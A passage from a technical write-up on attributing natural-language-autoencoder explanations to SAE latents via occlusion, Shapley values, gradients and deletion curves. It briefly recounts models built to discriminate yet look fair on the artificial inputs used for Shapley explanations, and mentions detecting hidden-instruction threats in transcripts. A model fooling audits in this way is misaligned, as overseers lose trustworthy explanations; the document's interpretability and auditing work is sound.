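The same shortcut works from the activation's side, where v(S) can be a list of the token log-probabilities of the saved explanation. We average these lists over the subsets of latents and then add up the tokens of each segment. A hundred latents and e have 2¹⁰¹ subsets, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is too many to evaluate, so in practice we have to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of subsets or orders.

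### Shapley values for the units inside a model

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies vector-valued Shapley scores to the internal units of several neural networks. Its method, Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, removes many combinations of units and averages each unit's contribution over sampled orderings of the units. When the output is an image, each unit's score is also an image, called a Shapley Mode.

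Their clearest example is a network that generates pictures of faces. They scored each of its 1,987 filters separately for every pixel of 32 generated faces. Filters in the first layer contributed mainly to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. The researchers then grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Removing a group linked to brown hair made the hair blond, and removing one linked to teeth turned open smiles into closed ones. Removing the groups for eyes and teeth together left a dark, unrealistic patch around the eyes.

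After losing the filters for teeth, the network still generated plausible faces, but with closed smiles. A verbalizer that loses a latent may likewise write a plausible alternative explanation, which is another reason to rescore the original wording.

The largest model they studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, of which only a few process each token. They measured each expert's contribution to arithmetic, language identification and knowledge of capital cities. Even using only 1,000 of the 256! possible orders, the analysis took almost nine days on one A100 processor. Removing one expert near the start of the network lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent, from 87.8 per cent, while removing all the other experts in its layer caused no significant drop.

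They then tested whether the arithmetic scores predicted performance on the GSM8K school maths problems, where the full model scored about 65 per cent. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring ones reduced it by only 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. The scores therefore identified important experts fairly well, even on a harder task than the one used to compute them.

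Mixtral's scores measured task performance, not the content of a text, so the study didn't link experts to particular sentences. Dixit and colleagues also note that individual scores can't show whether two units duplicate or depend on each other.

### Telling overlap from dependence

Both versions of the Korean example have Shapley values of 2, 2 and 1, so the values alone can't show whether the two Korean latents replace or need each other. An interaction index can. For parts i and j and a set S without them, it starts from

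Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This compares the effect of adding both parts with the effects of adding each one separately. The Shapley interaction index, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) defines it, averages this quantity over the other parts:

φᵢⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × Δᵢⱼ(S)

A negative value means the parts overlap, and a positive value means they work better together. If either Korean latent is enough on its own, their index is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. If both are needed, it is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. The universities latent has an index of 0 with each Korean latent in both cases.

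The index can detect overlap in a trained model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested it on a text classifier whose training data contained invented words. Two of the words were interchangeable, so either one could decide the classification. The index identified this type of evidence with an F1 score of 0.901, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.300 for a Bayesian method.

Overlap among more than two parts is harder to describe with pairwise indices. In our three-paragraph example, every pair has an index of −0.05, although the paragraphs share a single piece of content worth 0.10. Three separate overlaps of 0.05, one for each pair, would produce the same indices. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an output that is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Knowing only one or two inputs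 doesn't help predict the output, yet the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a value of 1/4 or −1/4. Some other indices give every pair 0 and so don't show the interaction.

Their alternative uses a part's smallest and largest contributions, along with its contribution to the empty set. The smallest contribution counts as unique. The contribution to the empty set minus the smallest counts as redundant, and the largest minus the contribution to the empty set counts as synergistic. For our first paragraph, the smallest contribution is 0.05, and both the largest and the one to the empty set are 0.15. It therefore has 0.05 of unique content, 0.10 of redundant content and no synergy, which matches how we constructed it. But minimum and maximum values are more sensitive to noise than averages, and we may miss the smallest contribution if we test only a sample of the subsets.

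Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads on the task of choosing the right name. Two kinds of head that detect repetition were largely redundant with each other. One of these kinds also worked together with the heads that suppress the repeated name, with almost no overlap. Another head scored −0.24 when tested alone but contributed as much as 0.78 in combination with others.

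Another, simpler option is to keep the contributions from each sampled order instead of only their average. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) plots these contributions for pairs of parts, and redundant and synergistic pairs form differently oriented L-shapes. In our example, the first paragraph contributes 0.15 when it comes first in the order and 0.05 otherwise, which the average of 0.083 does not show.

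### How large the interactions are

The closest measurements for SAE latents come from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active latents in one activation and removed different combinations of them, leaving the rest of the activation in place, including the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct. They tested 384 combinations on six behaviours, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then fitted a model that adds up one effect per latent and used it to predict the effects of removing combinations it hadn't been fitted to.

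The additive model predicted the measured effects well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairs raised this to 0.996. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, single effects left a median of about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained. This rose to 12 per cent when the researchers divided the same part of the activation along random directions instead of SAE latents. The effects of SAE latents, which people find easier to interpret, were therefore also closer to additive.

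If effects are nearly additive, occlusion and Shapley values will be close, and the extra computation for Shapley values may not be worthwhile. But steering effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 SAE directions to Llama's activations and measured the effect on its answers to 1,400 test questions. Single effects left about 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise effects reduced this to 39 per cent. The rescaling in an NLA may also make the verbalizer less additive than the behaviours they tested.

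A better SAE doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B, an activation's reconstruction quality was almost unrelated to how often the additive model predicted the wrong sign for a combination's effect.

Interactions also grow as the baseline moves further from the original. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scoring attention heads. The first replaces a head's output with its value from a different text. The second puts the head's original output back while the rest of the model processes the different text. The first resembles occlusion, and the second resembles adding a part to an empty set. If we treat the head and the rest of the network as two players, the head's Shapley value is the average of the two scores.

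When the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two scores ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar texts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Comparing the Korean announcement with a nearly identical one about Japanese should therefore make occlusion a better substitute for the Shapley value than comparing it with an unrelated text.

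### Equal shares and the actual mechanism

Shapley values divide a joint effect equally even if the model doesn't use the parts equally. Suppose the verbalizer normally takes the topic from the Korean language latent and uses the culture latent only when the first is missing. Both latents still get 2, because each combination scores the same as it would if the verbalizer used them interchangeably. We'd have to look inside the verbalizer to tell these cases apart. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this for GPT-2's heads by removing the primary heads and freezing the suspected backups at their original outputs. The model's preference for the correct name then fell sharply, which confirmed that the backups normally compensate when the primary heads are removed.

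The size of a part doesn't affect its share of a joint effect either. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies independent inputs that average zero. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each input gets 6.67. This is reasonable as a way to divide a result that needs all three inputs, but it doesn't show which input to change to alter the result most.

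The shares also depend on the baseline. If a claim needs both the universities latent and a Korean latent, a zero baseline divides the credit equally, while a baseline from the matching announcement about Japanese gives it all to the Korean latent. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example with two multiplied inputs to show that neither answer is wrong, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered.

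We can also restrict the orders we average over. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses causal knowledge to do this, for example by counting only orders in which causes come before their effects. The verbalizer writes paragraph 1 before paragraph 2, so we could leave out every order that puts 2 before 1. In our example, the values become 0.117, 0.100 and 0.483, and the first paragraph now gets more credit than the second. If we allow only the order 1, 2, 3, the values are the gains from adding one paragraph at a time, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.45. This restriction makes sense if we want to know where a topic first entered the text. It is harder to justify if we want to know how the reconstructor uses the text, since it receives all the paragraphs together. Kumar and colleagues consider the reliance on such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

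Equal shares also depend on how finely we divide the parts. Suppose a larger SAE replaces the Korean culture latent with two latents, either of which is enough for the claim. Each of the three Korean latents then gets 1.33. Culture's total rises from 2 to 2.67 and the language latent's share falls from 2 to 1.33, although the activation hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues describe this problem for duplicate inputs. Merging nearly parallel latents removes the simplest cases.

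They also question additivity, since adding two value functions often has no obvious meaning. That criticism is weaker here, because we add log-probabilities and projections anyway.

A Shapley value doesn't predict what happens when we remove a part. The Korean language latent has a Shapley value of 2, but removing it causes a loss of 0 units if either latent is enough and 4 if both are needed. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing inputs for a statistical model, where an input can have a positive Shapley value even when the model would do just as well without it. The occlusion score and the largest interactions are therefore worth reporting next to each Shapley value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends telling people affected by automated decisions how stable the scores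 are and whether strong interactions make them hard to interpret.

### Combinations that would never occur

Shapley values also depend on how the model responds to very unusual activations. Every size of combination gets the same weight, so with a hundred latents, about half the weight falls on activations that lack more than half of them. Many of these activations would never occur with ordinary text, and rescaling enlarges whatever remains. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some combinations shouldn't enter the average, and that including them can give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones.

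Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Slack and colleagues that exploited this weakness. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against people in realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations used to estimate Shapley values, so the explanations made the models look fair. An NLA's descriptions of activations with most of their latents missing may still tell us little about the original activation, even though the NLA isn't built to fool the test.

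One remedy is to fill each gap with values that usually accompany the parts we keep. This makes the combinations more realistic, but it can give credit to a latent that the verbalizer ignores. If that latent usually occurs with Korean topics, keeping it fills the gaps with values related to Korea, which makes the claim about Korea more probable. Estimating which values occur together also requires a separate model of the activations. Since we want to know what the verbalizer uses, it's better to replace removed parts independently and limit how far the activation can change.

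We can vary only the strongest latents and keep everything else in place, as Ma and colleagues did. When they halved the latents' contributions instead of removing them completely, the additive model ranked combinations better in eight of nine settings, so some of the interactions they measured came from the size of the intervention. However, the scores then divide only the effect of the chosen latents, and a latent left in place may still supply the same content.

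On the text side, the reconstructors trained on shortened explanations only partly solve the problem. Those explanations were cut only at the end, so a text without its first paragraph may still be unlike the training data.

We can also average a part's contributions separately for each size of combination before averaging across sizes. Suppose the Korean language latent contributes about 2 units whenever most of the activation is present, but anywhere from −5 to 9 when only a few latents remain. The erratic values probably come from the verbalizer reacting to a strange input. If so, the average over the larger combinations is a better guide to what the latent does in the original activation, although it no longer satisfies efficiency.

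## Computing the scores at an affordable cost

Occlusion takes one model run per part, but the number of subsets needed for an exact Shapley value doubles with each part we add. Ten segments have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so we can compute exact Shapley values for most explanations. Fifty active components have 2⁵⁰ subsets (about 10¹⁵), so we have to estimate their Shapley values.

### Counting runs and tokens

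The price of a run depends on the length of the text. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the released verbalizers write 130 tokens per activation on average. Suppose we cut such an explanation into ten segments of 13 tokens, and divide its activation into 50 components, one of which is the leftover e. Leaving out the fixed prompts, the costs are:

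| Method | Runs | Tokens for one activation | Tokens for a 1,000-token transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting each segment | 11 | 1,300 | 1.3 million |
| Exact Shapley values for the segments | 1,024 | 67,000 | 67 million |
| Removing each component | 51 | 6,600 | 6.6 million |
| Shapley values for the components from 200 orders | 9,802 | 1.3 million | 1.3 billion |

On a machine that processes 10,000 tokens a second, removing each component at every position of the transcript would take 11 minutes, and the 200 orders would take 35 hours. Each token on the text side also takes less compute, because the reconstructor has only about two-thirds as many layers as the target model.

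So far we have assumed that we rescore a saved explanation. If the verbalizer wrote a new one each time, removing 50 components would take about 6,600 passes instead of 51. For the longest explanations of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at nearly 500 tokens, it would take about 25,000.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this writing. It computes Shapley values for parts of the long documents that a model uses to answer questions, and stores every answer so far in a tree. For each new combination of parts, one pass checks whether the model would produce one of these answers, and the model writes a new one only if it wouldn't. Together with other savings, this cut the time for word-level scores from hours to minutes. But the answers were often as short as a name. A 130-token explanation will rarely recur word for word, so a verbalizer could usually reuse only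 the text before the first difference.

For a whole transcript, skipping most positions saves the most computation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* looked for explanations that mention a threat, such as an instruction hidden in a document. On three of its four datasets, explaining 5 per cent of positions achieved 95.8 per cent of the success rate of explaining all of them. A simple classifier chose the positions from the layout of the chat, for example whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. The classifier needs labelled transcripts of the same kind, but it doesn't have to run the target model. On the fourth dataset, the explanations at most positions mentioned the threat, so choosing positions this way helped little.

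### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate of a Shapley value uses a random sample of orders:

1. Shuffle the components.
2. Start from the constant b alone and score the saved explanation.
3. Add the components back in the shuffled order, and rescore the explanation after each one.
4. Credit each component with the change that it caused.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Each order requires 49 runs, one for each combination between the empty one and the complete one. All orders share the runs for the empty and complete combinations, so 200 orders take 200 × 49 + 2 = 9,802 runs. We use the same runs for every segment, and the estimates add up to the correct total however few orders we use.

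If a component's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of σ, averaging over m orders gives a standard error of σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The claim about Korea, for example, gains 4 units from either of two latents. The language latent contributes 4 in half of all orders and 0 in the rest, so its Shapley value and σ are both 2. The standard error is 0.28 with 50 orders, 0.14 with 200, and 0.07 with 800.

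We can do much better by following each order with its reverse. The language latent then comes before the culture latent exactly once per pair, so every pair gives exactly 2. This works whenever parts interact only two at a time. Let mᵢ be the effect of component i on its own and mᵢⱼ the extra effect of having both i and j. In any order, i contributes mᵢ plus mᵢⱼ for every j before it. In the reverse order, it contributes mᵢ plus mᵢⱼ for every j after it. The average of the two is

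mᵢ + ½ Σ mᵢⱼ

which is the Shapley value. For 50 components, one order and its reverse take only 100 runs.

Ma, Mei and Sala's experiments with SAE latents suggest that this is often nearly true for removals, but less so for added directions. Nobody has measured the interactions in a verbalizer. It's therefore sensible to use about ten pairs, or 982 runs, and to compute the standard error from the differences between pairs.

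### Fitting a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the Shapley values at once by fitting a formula that adds up one number per part:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + sum of φᵢ over the parts i in S

It minimises the squared errors of this formula, with each combination weighted by

π(S) = (n − 1) / (number of sets of size |S| × |S| × (n − |S|))

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula must match those two exactly. If the fit also includes every other combination, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

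The three-paragraph example from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. The paragraphs reach an FVE of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55 alone, and 0.70 together. With three parts, all the remaining weights are equal. The second and third paragraphs reach 0.65 without the first, so the first contributes 0.05 when added last and 0.15 when added first, an average of 0.10. The same averages for the second and third are 0.15 and 0.50. The three averages add up to 0.75, which is 0.05 more than the paragraphs reach together, so the fit lowers each by a third of that excess. The results are 0.083, 0.133 and 0.483, the same as the averages over all six orders.

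With 50 components we can fit only a sample of the combinations. The weights are largest for very small and very large combinations: all those of size 1 together count about 13 times as much as all those of size 25. The error again falls roughly with the square root of the sample size. As Boetius and colleagues point out, we can't tell from a single fit how large the error is, so we have to repeat the fit with different samples. They also compared KernelSHAP with two newer estimators, LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR, on small networks whose exact Shapley values they knew. LeverageSHAP, which chooses its combinations differently, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

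For an attribution matrix, sampled orders are usually more convenient than a regression. They need no fitting, and they show how a component's contribution varies from one order to the next, which a regression does not show.

### Grouping the parts

We can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping the parts. The Owen value treats each group as a single player, and then divides the group's credit among its members. For part i it is

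φᵢ = Σ w(T) Σ w(R) [v(T ∪ R ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ R)]

Here T runs over combinations of the other groups, with each group either entirely present or entirely absent, and R runs over subsets of i's own group. The weights w are the usual Shapley weights, first for the groups and then for the members of one group.

Sixteen components have 65,536 subsets, but if we put them into four groups of four, the Owen values need only 464 of those subsets. Larger sets of components need groups within groups. If we repeatedly split 128 components in half, we can compute exact Owen values with about 10,900 runs. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that with such a hierarchy, the computation grows roughly with the square or the cube of the number of parts, instead of exponentially.

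Grouping also helps with near-duplicates, such as the two culture latents from a larger SAE that lowered the language latent's Shapley value. If we put those two in one group, the language latent gets 2 again and each culture latent gets 1.

But if we group the language latent with one of the culture latents, those two get 1 each and the remaining culture latent gets 2. The scores therefore depend on how we choose the groups. Zhou and colleagues found the same with images, where groups based on a regular grid or similar colours cut across objects and produced noisy attributions. For SAE latents, we could group those whose directions have a high cosine similarity, as long as we choose the groups before computing any scores.

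### Screening before the full calculation

Most of an activation's latents probably have little effect on any particular sentence. We can use a method that takes little compute to look for the few that matter, then compute exact Shapley values only for those. Enouen and colleagues did something similar with text, scoring whole documents first, then the sentences in the important documents, then the words in the important sentences.

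Screening by occlusion alone would discard both Korean latents when either is enough for the claim. To catch such pairs, we also add each component alone to b, which takes another 51 runs. We then keep every component that scores highly on either test. If ten remain, we can compute their exact Shapley values with 1,024 further runs, leaving the discarded components in place. The whole procedure uses about 146,000 tokens.

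Both tests can still miss some redundant components. Suppose that three latents concern Korea and any two of them are enough for the claim. Adding one to b or removing one from the complete activation has no effect, so both tests give 0 for all three, although each has a Shapley value of 1.33. We can detect the omission because we know from the same runs that the claim gains 4 units between b and the complete activation. If neither set of scores adds up to roughly that total, it's safer to sample orders over all the components.

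### Gradient approximations

Gradients replace the removals with a prediction of their effects. For each segment j, we compute gⱼ, the gradient of the segment's log-probability with respect to the activation. It gives the slope of the score in every direction, so the effect of removing component i is approximately

Aᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢdᵢ · gⱼ

This method is called input times gradient. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), interpretability researchers later reinvented it as attribution patching. It takes one forward pass in total and one backward pass per segment, however many components there are. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so three paragraphs take about as much as seven forward passes. The saving is modest for 50 components, but it would matter more for the verbalizer of Bazzani and Mossing, which receives activations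 from 28 layers. With a hundred latents per layer, removing each in turn would take 2,801 runs.

The approximation fails when the score doesn't change roughly linearly between the original activation and the altered one. Suppose a claim's score rises by 4 units as a latent grows from zero to half its strength, then stays flat. Removing the latent lowers the score by 4 units, but the slope at full strength is 0, so the approximation gives the latent no credit. The risk is greater for large components, because removing them changes the activation more. The leftover e can be one of these, and measuring the effect of removing it directly takes only one run.

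Another problem is that an NLA rescales the activation, so lengthening it doesn't change what the verbalizer receives. The slope in the direction of h is therefore exactly 0, and the approximate scores of all the components, including b and e, add up to 0. The scores may still rank the components usefully, but they can't be read as shares of a total.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, solves both problems by averaging the slope at several points on a straight line from b to h. In the example of the latent that stops mattering at half strength, the slope is 8 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is the correct 4. The scores also add up to the difference between the complete activation and b. They resemble Shapley values but can differ. If a claim depends on the product xy², where x and y are the strengths of two latents, Shapley values divide the credit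 equally, while integrated gradients give y twice as much as x. With ten points and three paragraphs, the method takes about as much compute as 70 forward passes.

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where each method ranks a language model's attention heads and MLP blocks by their importance to an answer. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked components, and gives the rest their values from a different text. Its main score, CPR, measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives, averaged over sets of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues added a second score, compactness, which measures how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. The table shows averages over 12 pairs of models and tasks:

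| Ranking method | CPR | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoring each component alone | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Replacing each component alone | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1.30 | 0.47 |

Input times gradient was much worse than actually replacing the components, and on several tasks it was no better than chance. Integrated gradients did better than replacement, perhaps because testing one component at a time misses components that back each other up. Using thirty integration points was no better than using ten. GIM, which needs only one backward pass, did nearly as well by changing how gradients pass through attention. Its developers argue that ordinary gradients fail there because attention weights close to 0 or 1 hardly respond to small changes. Restoring one component at a time gave poor results, which suggests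 that screening components this way is risky, since a component may do nothing until several others are present.

Heads and MLP blocks are large components. When Arora and colleagues ranked single neurons, input times gradient and integrated gradients each averaged about 1.5. This result is encouraging for SAE latents, most of which are also small parts of an activation, but the experiment used neurons throughout a model, not the input to a verbalizer.

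*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also avoids gradients. Its method records how strongly each attention head and neuron responded during one forward pass and holds those strengths fixed. This reduces the computation to sums, so the method can pass credit for a word backwards in proportion to what each component contributed. In language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for how strongly components influence each other agreed well with the effects of actually removing components, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. But components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when the task was absent. They could be identified only by comparison with a matched prompt, where their credit didn't fall sharply as it did for the components that mattered for the task. If someone applied the method to a verbalizer,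 comparing each explanation with one for a closely related text would be a precaution that takes little computation.

### Matryoshka attribution and trained predictors

Arora and colleagues' own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns the ranking by trial and error. Every component starts with a score of 0. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and gives component i a weight of

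αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + cₖ)

where sᵢ is its score, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and cₖ makes the weights add up to k. Each component then takes a value between its original one (α = 1) and its value from a different text (α = 0). The method measures how well the model's behaviour survives and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Because k varies, the same scores have to work for small and large sets, which fit inside each other like Russian dolls.

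In September 2026 the method led the benchmark's public leaderboard with a score of 5.6 for ranking the connections between components, against 1.95 for the runner-up. For ranking heads and MLP blocks, it reached a CPR of 2.06 after 500 training steps. Replacing the components individually scored 1.15 and took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task.

The lead is less impressive than it looks because a method can raise its CPR by exaggerating the behaviour instead of reproducing it. CPR can exceed 1 when the preference for the right answer is stronger than in the complete model, for instance because the set leaves out components that weaken that preference. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution scored 0.48 and integrated gradients 0.47.

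It also fits an attribution matrix poorly. Training optimises a single number, so each segment would require its own run. For three paragraphs, 500 steps each would take about as much compute as 4,500 forward passes, more than four times as much as ten pairs of orders. Adding the same amount to every score makes no difference to the method, so the scores rank the components but don't show each one's share of the effect. Arora and colleagues learned one ranking from many examples, which is probably the best use of the method here too. For example, it could find the latents that matter for sentences about a user's nationality across thousands of explanations.

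Another shortcut is to train a model to predict the results of removals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with values from another text. For example, they would run a model on "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" at one token and a block of layers, and record whether the output changed and what it became. They then trained a second model to predict the result from the text, the location and the inserted vector. In a similar task, a model predicted whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer.

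Models generally predicted the results for themselves better than for other models. On the related task of describing SAE latents, a model trained on its own latents needed only 0.8 per cent of the data to match a baseline that copied the description of the most similar known latent. This favours NLAs because the verbalizer is a language model, so a copy of it could learn to predict the verbalizer's attributions. Removing 50 components from each of 1,000 activations would use about 6.6 million tokens and yield 50,000 training examples, comparable to the tens of thousands that Li and colleagues used.

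Such a predictor could fill a matrix without running the verbalizer on any altered activation. But Li and colleagues predicted whether an output changes, not by how much, and studied ordinary outputs instead of explanations. A predictor may also learn which latents and sentences usually occur together, and so miss the unusual cases that an auditor most wants to find. The auditor would need to check the strongest predicted links by actually removing the latents.

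### Exact bounds for small networks

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, which makes it at least as difficult as the hardest problems in NP. *Verified SHAP*, by Boetius and colleagues, sometimes avoids testing every combination by proving limits on many of them at once. It starts with all combinations in one group, and calculates the lowest and highest values that the network could produce for any of them, layer by layer. Then it splits the group in two according to whether a chosen part is present, and repeats this with the groups whose limits are furthest apart. If a group fixes s parts, r of them as present, its total weight in the Shapley value is

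1 / ((s + 1) × number of ways to choose r parts from s)

The weighted limits therefore give a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value, and the bounds tighten with every split.

On networks for tabular data, the method computed exact values for problems with up to 2²⁵ combinations (about 34 million) in roughly five minutes. For one dataset with 2⁶⁰ combinations, it took 13 seconds to narrow each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output. It found no useful bounds for three other datasets, all with fewer than 60 inputs. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, it computed exact values for 64 image regions in 34 seconds, because most combinations gave the same output.

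The method took 25 seconds on one network with a piecewise-linear activation function and 670 seconds when the function was tanh, which is smooth. Verbalizers have billions of parameters and many smooth operations, so bounds calculated layer by layer would probably become too loose to be useful. For now, the method is mainly useful for testing estimators such as KernelSHAP against exact answers.

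### Choosing a method

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for up to about ten parts, so they need not be estimated. Nearly all work with segments stays within that limit.

We should group near-duplicate latents first. For tens of components, we can then score each one by removing it and by adding it alone, which takes about 100 runs. If the two sets of scores agree and add up to the total change, the components hardly interact and occlusion is enough. If they don't, we can estimate Shapley values from ten pairs of opposite orders, which takes about 130,000 tokens per activation. If two important components are too close to rank, more pairs will reduce the error.

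When there are hundreds or thousands of components, integrated gradients can be used to select the 20 or so most promising. Those components and e should then be tested by actually removing them before anyone relies on the links.

For a long transcript, it's better to score fewer positions than to use a worse method. Using ten pairs of component orders at 5 per cent of the positions in a 1,000-token transcript takes 6.4 million tokens, slightly fewer than removing each component once at every position.

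## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An occlusion score correctly records the effect of removing one part, but the conclusions we draw from it can still be wrong. A ranking of latents may no longer hold once several of them are removed, or a link may disappear when we replace a part with its average instead of zero. Sampled Shapley values and gradient scores are estimates, so they can also be inaccurate. To test an attribution, we use its scores to predict the effect of further changes, and then make those changes.

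### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests a ranking of components for one segment of the explanation:

1. Rank the components by their scores for the segment.
2. Remove the top component, then the top two, and so on until only the constant b is left. Rescore the segment at each step.
3. Repeat this with the components in random orders.
4. Compare the average heights of the curves.

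A good ranking makes the segment's score fall early, so its curve lies below those of the random orders. An insertion curve starts from b and adds the components back in ranked order. It should rise early and lie above the random curves.

Either of two Korean latents is enough to supply the same 4 units of support for the claim about Korea. A universities latent adds 1, and we now include a promotion latent that adds 0.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 1 and 0.5, which puts the Korean latents first, while occlusion gives both of them 0 and puts them last. The table shows how much of the claim's support remains after each step.

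| Latents removed | Shapley order | Occlusion order | Average over random orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of steps 1 to 3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The Shapley ranking passes, and the occlusion ranking does worse than random orders. The insertion curves give the same result, with averages of 4.3 for the Shapley order, 2.7 for the occlusion order and 3.9 for random orders. But no ranking can produce a lower score than occlusion after the first removal, because occlusion starts with the latent whose removal alone lowers the score the most. A test that removes only the top component therefore can't show that occlusion's ranking is worse than another.

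The random curves need no extra runs if we have already sampled orders to estimate Shapley values. The scores from each sampled order form an insertion curve, and the same scores in reverse form a deletion curve. With 50 components, each ranked curve takes 49 runs.

A ranking can easily beat random order, because a long component probably matters more than a short one for almost any sentence. We should therefore also compare it with rankings by length alone and by scores for a different segment. If the first paragraph's ranking predicts losses in the third paragraph as well as the third paragraph's own ranking does, the matrix has not linked components to particular paragraphs.

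Rescaling distorts the later steps of a deletion curve and the early steps of an insertion curve, where most of the activation is missing, so the first few removals should get the most weight. For text, curves are useful only for longer lists of sentences or claims. With three paragraphs, we can measure all eight combinations.

### Shapley values and single deletion on classifiers

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (November 2026) compared attribution methods on decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The methods attributed the model's output to the words of the input. Sixty inputs were pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether the second followed from the first. Another forty were artificial emergency notes, and the model had to decide how urgently the patient needed care.

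The table shows the average probability of the model's original answer along each curve, for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits one number per word to the results of many combinations, but it gives more weight to combinations close to the full text.

| Ranking | Sentence pairs, deletion | Sentence pairs, insertion | Emergency notes, deletion | Emergency notes, insertion |
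| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single deletion | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Every method did much better than random order. KernelSHAP had the lowest deletion curves of the three methods. Across six models, it also beat single deletion when Delaunay removed the top-ranked words together. But single deletion had the best insertion curve for the sentence pairs, so the advantage of Shapley values is clearer for deletion than for insertion.

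One emergency note shows how single deletion fails. The note described a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and a 4-billion-parameter model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this probability by no more than 0.008, because the remaining symptoms were enough to support the prediction. Single deletion therefore ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words. KernelSHAP's top five included "slurred", "sudden" and "droop".

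Single deletion nevertheless agreed best with people's expectations. On the sentence pairs, human annotators had highlighted 59 per cent of its top words, compared with 57 per cent of KernelSHAP's. Single deletion also picked out more of the words describing decisive symptoms in the emergency notes. A reader who judged an attribution matrix by whether its links looked sensible might therefore prefer the less faithful method.

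### Testing with a different kind of removal

A deletion curve favours a method that removes parts the same way the test does. Suppose that setting a latent to zero produces an activation unlike any in the verbalizer's training, and a sentence becomes less probable only for that reason. Occlusion gives the latent a high score, and a deletion curve that also sets latents to zero reproduces the drop in probability, so the ranking passes the test. If the drop disappears when we replace the latent with its average value instead, the unusual activation caused the first result.

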